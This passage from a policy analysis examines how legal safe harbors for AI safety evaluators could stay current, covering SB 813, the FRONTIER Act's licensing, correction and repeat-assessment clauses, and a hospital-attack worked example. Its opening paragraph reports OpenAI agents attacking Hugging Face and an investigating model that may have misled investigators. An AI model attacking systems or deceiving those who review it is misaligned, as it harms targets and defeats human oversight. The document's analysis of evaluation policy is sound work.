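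Organizations that are not worried about lawsuits over missed capabilities, such as AISI, a government body, and METR, a nonprofit, pay for much of the work of inventing better tests. Developers also pay for some of it, which creates a conflict of interest. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) describes METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. The investigation used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free, and relied on an OpenAI model from the same family as the attackers to read more than 70,000 messages. The investigators could not rule out that this model had misled them.

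If outsiders invent most new testing methods, a safe harbor for commercial evaluators may not slow invention much. The larger risk is that those evaluators will be slow to adopt what AISI and METR publish. AISI's finding about token limits has been free to read since March 2026, but an evaluator protected for using a limit of 2.5 million tokens would have no legal reason to act on it.

### What a fixed protocol does well

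AISI still uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens for some purposes, although its own research shows how much the limit lowers models' measured ability. AISI explains that without the limit, models succeed so often on its narrow hacking tasks that it cannot calculate their time horizons. With the limit and a simple set of tools, AISI understates every model's ability but can compare the models with each other.

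AISI gave a range of models the same 70 tasks, with five attempts at each and the same limit. It found that GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, did about as well at hacking as the best closed models released four months earlier. A government estimating how soon criminals will have a certain ability needs this kind of comparison, and could not get it from evaluators who each used their own method.

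A fixed protocol also makes a result easier to interpret. *Frontier Lag* argues that a claim about a model's abilities that omits the elicitation method is really a claim about a testing configuration. If every report follows the same published procedure, readers at least know the configuration.

However, the comparisons are not completely fair, because newer models gain more from extra computing and a low limit therefore holds them back more. In a July 2026 analysis of models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend in hacking ability was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens than with a limit of 2.5 million. A regulator that relied on the lower limit would underestimate both what models can do and how quickly they are improving.

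Brundage and colleagues want auditors to follow a standardized process but choose their own methods and widen the investigation when problems emerge. They also worry that auditing will turn into a checkbox exercise, though even that would improve some evaluators' work. With no protocol, an evaluator could try 15 tasks once each and call it extensive testing, and the claim would be hard to contradict. If the protocol requires 350 attempts, a client can count them in the logs, and a second evaluator can repeat the test on the same model. Because success rates vary by chance, and AISI warns that its own samples are too small to estimate them precisely, a repeat test would be more likely to expose invented results than minor shortcuts.

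## Rules that keep a safe harbor up to date

A safe harbor that protects evaluators who follow a protocol needs a way to end that protection once the protocol is out of date. Lawmakers can revise the protocol on a schedule, revoke the licenses of evaluators that fall behind, or make protection depend on more than following the protocol. California's SB 813 and the July version of the FRONTIER Act have several such rules, though neither uses them directly to decide whether an injured person can sue over an outdated test.

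To compare the options, suppose that in the hospital case the protocol was published the previous July and following it gives evaluators a complete defense. The protocol does not include the extra training, which appeared in a paper in November and would have cost the evaluator $50,000 in January.

### Expiry dates and scheduled review

The June 2026 draft of SB 813 required a state commission to review its testing standards at least once a year. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, an amendment changed this to "regularly" so that the commission would not be constantly reviewing a growing number of standards. The signed law has no commission, but it still requires the Government Operations Agency to "regularly review" its requirements and criteria. The agency could review them every five years and argue that it had complied.

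The final law also left out some smaller provisions that would have helped. The June draft required the commission to publish when each standard was last revised, so a client or a court could see how old the standard was. It also allowed outside experts to submit advanced standards for consideration and the commission to run pilot programs to test whether its standards worked.

The review duty in the signed text may not cover the standards that matter in court. It applies to the agency's own "requirements and criteria", while the clause on lawsuits refers to an audit against "a standard identified under this chapter", which might belong to ISO or an AI company. The agency cannot revise someone else's standard, and the law does not clearly require it to stop recognizing an old one.

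The July version of the FRONTIER Act has a similar gap. The Under Secretary would have to review the rules for developers' safety frameworks every year, but the bill sets no schedule for reviewing the minimum requirements for evaluators' assessments.

Even a strict annual review is slow. If better methods appear at random times, the next review comes an average of six months later. If revising the protocol takes another six months and evaluators then get a one-year grace period, like Ohio's for security frameworks, an evaluator could ignore a better method for two years on average without losing protection.

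An expiry date is stronger than a duty to review, because protection ends if the standards body misses the deadline. The body could get around the expiry date by reissuing the same protocol with a new one, and developers could rush their tests through before a tougher edition arrives. If the body is late, every evaluator loses protection at once, including careful evaluators. A gentler rule would weaken the protection as the protocol ages. Following the protocol would be a complete defense for the first six months, a rebuttable presumption for the next six, and ordinary evidence of care after that.

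In the hospital case, a protocol that lasted one year would still be valid in January, and the evaluator would win. A protocol that lasted six months would have expired just before the test, and the evaluator would have to defend its work to a jury. The test would be equally good in both cases, but the evaluator could have looked up the expiry date in advance.

### Losing a license over obsolete methods

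Under the July bill, an organization applying for an IVO license must explain how it will keep its benchmarks and methods up to date. Section 3(c) requires the Under Secretary to revoke a license after finding that "evolution of technology renders the IVO's methods obsolete" for verifying that catastrophic risks are under control. Panels of experts on particular risks can advise on these decisions.

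The bill does not define "obsolete", set a deadline for the finding or give the IVO time to update its methods, although regulations could do all three. The clause also doesn't depend on fault, so an IVO whose methods were overturned by a new discovery last week could face the same finding as one that had ignored years of research.

The bill gives IVOs a defense if they reported a problem and recommended a fix, but only in cases where models they verified turn out to be unsafe. An IVO whose methods are obsolete has no such defense, even if it was the first to tell the government that the methods had stopped working. This gives evaluators a reason to keep quiet about weaknesses that they are usually the first to notice. Lawmakers could instead give an IVO that reports its methods as obsolete a fixed period, such as 90 days, to replace them.

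SB 813 does not list obsolete methods among the grounds for suspending an IVO, though "failures to adhere to appropriate standards" might cover some cases. IVOs must send the state annual summaries of their methods, so officials could notice obsolete ones.

Revocation may be too drastic to use often. The largest developers would have to retain a licensed IVO, and if only three existed, revoking one's license could leave its clients without an assessor. An IVO could also make it harder to show that its methods are out of date by describing them vaguely, since a phrase like "leading elicitation techniques" would still apply as techniques changed. Supporters still see the bill's auditing rules as a strength. Capitol Releases quotes Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing nonprofit, praising its "strong auditing provisions" while asking for further improvements to the text.

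Revoking the IVO's license in July would not help the hospital, because the bill's immunity depends on whether the IVO had a license when it did the assessment. Revocation would protect only the people who might have relied on the IVO's next assessment.

### Correcting earlier findings

Section 5(i) of the July bill requires an IVO to file a supplemental report within seven days of determining that its earlier finding of acceptable safety is no longer valid, whether because of new information, new abilities or changes to the model. The IVO must send the report to the government and the developer at the same time. In it, the IVO must explain what changed, whether a catastrophe may be imminent, and what more the developer should do.

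The developer then has seven days to describe its response, and the IVO has another seven to give an opinion on whether that response is adequate. The developer must send its response and the opinion to the Under Secretary within 21 days of receiving the supplemental report.

The seven-day period starts only when the IVO "determines" that something is wrong, so an IVO could delay it by not looking for problems. The bill limits this delay by requiring a full assessment report at least every six months. Developers must publish a redacted copy of each regular assessment report but not of supplemental reports, so a hospital could read the clean January result on the developer's website and never see the correction.

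Evaluators may also worry that a correction will look like an admission that the first test was careless. Under American evidence law, if a landlord fixes a staircase after someone falls, the injured person generally cannot use the repair to prove negligence. Lawmakers could treat corrected reports the same way.

Under section 5(h), the Under Secretary can order a repeat assessment at any time, for example to validate earlier findings or after a serious incident. Repeat assessments could provide some of the missing evidence on how often evaluators overlook an ability, if the second team uses better methods. The bill does not require better methods or a different team.

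Random checks would find very little. In the earlier worked example, protocol testing misses two dangerous abilities in every 100 evaluations. If officials repeated ten of those 100 with extended testing at $200,000 each, they would spend $2 million a year and find a missed ability about once every seven years. This is partly because extended testing would also miss a quarter of them. Officials would do better to pick models similar to ones on which a new technique has just succeeded.

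If the safe harbor included a duty to correct, the evaluator in the hospital case would still be protected for its January test. But if it learned of the second team's result on July 3 and said nothing, it could be liable for an attack on August 1 that a prompt warning would have prevented. If the criminals attacked on July 5, within the seven days, the hospital would have no claim against the evaluator.

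### What the evaluator knew

A safe harbor can exclude evaluators that knew of a materially stronger method, or of a warning sign in their own results, and did nothing. Utah's data security law has a similar exception for known threats. Courts apply such an exception after harm has occurred, mainly by reading the evaluator's messages and logs, so it costs regulators little but makes the lawsuit expensive for everyone involved.

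The hospital could sue if the evaluator's staff discussed the November paper in December and skipped the training to save money, but the evaluator would win if nobody at the company had read the paper.

That result gives evaluators a reason to avoid learning about better methods. In the worked example, suppose the expected payout for each missed ability is $5 million. An evaluator that has never heard of extended testing does protocol testing, keeps its protection and spends $100,000. Once it learns about extended testing, it must either spend $200,000 on that or do protocol testing without protection, which also costs $200,000 on average. Not knowing therefore saves it $100,000 per evaluation. Patent law has produced the same behavior, with some companies telling their engineers not to read other people's patents because courts can increase damages for deliberate infringement.

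Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a company had copied a competitor's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The US Supreme Court held that willful blindness requires a belief that a fact probably exists and deliberate steps to avoid learning it. An evaluator that simply stopped reading new research might not count as willfully blind.

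A published bulletin would work better. A body such as CAISI or AISI could list new methods with good evidence behind them, and the law could treat every evaluator as knowing about a method 30 days after it was listed. Evaluators would gain nothing by ignoring new research and would not have to read every preprint. Adding an entry is also much quicker than revising a standard. If the bulletin had listed the training on December 1, the January evaluator would have lost its protection whether or not anyone there had read the paper. Someone would still have to decide which methods were "materially" stronger, and inventors would lobby to have their methods included.

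Warning signs need a different rule because they are in the evaluator's own files. In the version of the case where the model kept stopping one step short of a break-in, the evaluator should not escape liability because it never read its transcripts. But 350 attempts at up to 50 million tokens each could produce 17.5 billion tokens, far more than people can read. The law could require evaluators to search the transcripts with software for near misses and unexplained stops, then have a person review the results.

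### Equal protection for better methods

None of the rules described so far protects an evaluator that replaces part of the protocol with something better. Lawmakers could extend the safe harbor to any documented replacement that is at least as demanding as the original step.

Other fields already accept alternatives to prescribed methods. The International Building Code, the model for most American building codes, lets officials approve an alternative design if it is at least equivalent to the prescribed one in strength, fire resistance, safety and other respects. The US regulator of public company auditors treats many steps in its standards as presumptively mandatory, which means an auditor can skip one only by showing that other actions achieved the standard's objective.

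Equivalence is harder to show for AI tests than for a beam. An evaluator could run the old and new methods on older models known to have the ability being tested. If the old method finds it in eight models out of ten and the new one finds it in nine, the new method looks at least as good, but a difference of one model could easily be luck. Larger comparisons cost more, and few evaluators have access to many suitable models.

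The evaluator should have to record the departure and the reasons for it before seeing any results. Otherwise it could run the whole protocol, notice that the model passed some awkward tasks, and replace them with others that sounded harder. A standards body could approve departures in advance, which would give the evaluator more certainty but might take months. If a court judged the departure afterward instead, the evaluator could start at once but would carry the risk of being wrong.

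This rule would not change the result of the hospital's lawsuit, since the evaluator followed the protocol and would keep its defense. But under the rule, the evaluator could have dropped some outdated tasks in January and spent the money on the training without giving up its protection, and it might then have found the ability. The rule removes only the legal obstacle, and a developer's lawyers could still insist on the standard test.

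### Protection for professional judgment

Accounting scholars Peecher, Solomon and Trotman argued in *An accountability framework for financial statement auditors and related research questions* (2013) that the existing system for holding auditors accountable relies too heavily on penalties for bad outcomes. They wanted it to give more weight to the quality of the auditor's judgment process, and to use rewards as well as penalties. A related proposal, the audit judgment rule, would stop courts and regulators from second-guessing a reasonable judgment that an auditor made in good faith and by a rigorous process.

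The model is the business judgment rule, under which American courts rarely question a decision by company directors who were informed, acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest. Directors can lose this protection through carelessness. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court ruled against directors who had approved the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, even though the sale price was well above the market price.

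For AI evaluators, a rule like this would reverse the incentive to stay ignorant. Suppose the January evaluator's team wrote a memo for its file, noting that the November paper tested only two small models and explaining why the team spent its money on more attempts instead. The evaluator would be protected even if the jury would have chosen differently. An evaluator that had never looked for new methods would lose because it could not show that its decision was informed. Under the knowledge exception, the first evaluator would lose and the second would be protected.

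The obvious way to game the rule is to write a memo that makes a bad decision look well reasoned. After *Van Gorkom*, boards routinely paid bankers for written opinions that a sale price was fair, and those opinions are not always reliable. A court could ask for records made at the time of the decision, but an evaluator could still use the same paragraph in every file.

A deeper objection is that one reason courts defer to company directors does not apply to AI evaluators. Shareholders want companies to take risks, and they can spread their money across many companies. The public does not hire anyone to take risks with safety tests, and patients cannot spread the risk of an attack on their hospital. But courts also defer to directors because judges know little about business, and that reason applies more strongly to AI evaluation.

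Regulators have been cautious about the idea even for accountants. In 2008 an advisory committee to the US Securities and Exchange Commission considered a safe harbor for accounting judgments but recommended only that the agency explain how it assesses whether such judgments are reasonable. The July FRONTIER bill calls for IVOs' "professional judgment" on how often to report and whether a developer's fixes are adequate, but immunity does not depend on how well they exercise it.

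### A fixed minimum with open-ended search

Lawmakers could also have the evaluator complete a fixed set of tests, then spend a required budget looking for abilities in whatever way it thought best, and disclose which promising methods it had not tried. The fixed tests would let people compare models and check the logs. The open search would leave room in every evaluation for new methods that no standards body had yet approved.

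Suppose the open-ended search adds $25,000 to a $100,000 protocol and finds a quarter of the abilities that the protocol misses. Over 1,000 evaluations, it would cost $25 million and reduce misses from 20 to 15, or $5 million for each miss avoided. Extended testing costs about $6.7 million for each miss avoided, but it avoids three times as many. These figures are invented, and nobody knows how much an open search would find.

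A lazy evaluator could use its 25% to repeat easy tests, or make the disclosure useless by listing every published technique. In response, a regulator could require a log of the search and limit the disclosure to the few omitted methods that the evaluator considered most likely to change the result.

The July bill partly covers the disclosure of untried methods. IVOs must describe their methods and any limits on their access or their ability to assess the developer properly, and a senior person must certify that the report omits nothing material. But a decision to skip an available technique is not clearly a limit on the IVO's ability, so a specific duty to disclose untried methods would add to these requirements.

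In the hospital case, the evaluator had $25,000, but further training would have cost $50,000. The evaluator would still have kept its protection if it had spent the money on a serious search and reported that it had not tried further training. The developer would then have released the model knowing that this test was missing. Because the developer could have paid for the test, the hospital would have a better case against it than against the evaluator.

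### How the rules compare

The ratings in the table are rough, and assume that lawmakers draft each rule sensibly.

| Rule | Predictability for evaluators | Room for new methods | Dependence on a capable regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry dates and review | High until the expiry date | Low between revisions | High |
| License loss for obsolete methods | Low unless regulations define "obsolete" | Moderate | Very high |
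| Corrections and repeat assessments | Moderate | Moderate, but only after the first test | Moderate for corrections, high for repeat assessments |
| Exception for known methods and warnings | Low, or moderate with a bulletin | Moderate | Low, or high with a bulletin |
| Equal protection for documented departures | Moderate | High | Low if courts decide, high if officials approve in advance |
| Protection for professional judgment | Moderate | High | Low |
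| Fixed minimum with open-ended search | High for the minimum, moderate for the search | High | Moderate |

The rules that leave the most room for new methods mostly rely on courts or on evaluators themselves. They suit a government that cannot hire enough specialists to keep a protocol current, but they shift the uncertainty to the courts, where evaluators wanted a safe harbor to remove it. Some of the rules also reduce each other's drawbacks. For example, a knowledge exception does less harm if an evaluator can keep its protection by giving good reasons for not using a method it knew about.

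No jurisdiction appears to have made any of these rules a condition of legal protection for AI evaluators. Several are used in other fields. Ohio and Connecticut set deadlines for adopting revised security frameworks, and building officials approve equivalent designs. The business judgment rule has long protected directors, but the audit judgment rule is still a proposal. European rules for testing banks' cybersecurity require testers to imitate real attackers for at least 12 weeks, which resembles the open-ended search, but they give the testers no safe harbor.

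Among the AI measures, only SB 813's requirement for regular review is law, and the criteria to be reviewed are not due until 2028. The clauses on obsolete methods, supplemental reports and repeat assessments come from the July FRONTIER bill, which LegiScan lists as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Lori Trahan's revised version of that bill still relies on IVOs, as does the rival MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act would avoid much of the problem by placing government evaluators inside AI companies, but Hashim and colleagues note that most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

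Companies could adopt some of these rules sooner through private contracts. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31. Those companies could put an expiry date on each report, require corrections within a week and pay for an open-ended search. They could also agree not to sue an auditor that had met these terms, though that agreement would not bind an injured patient.
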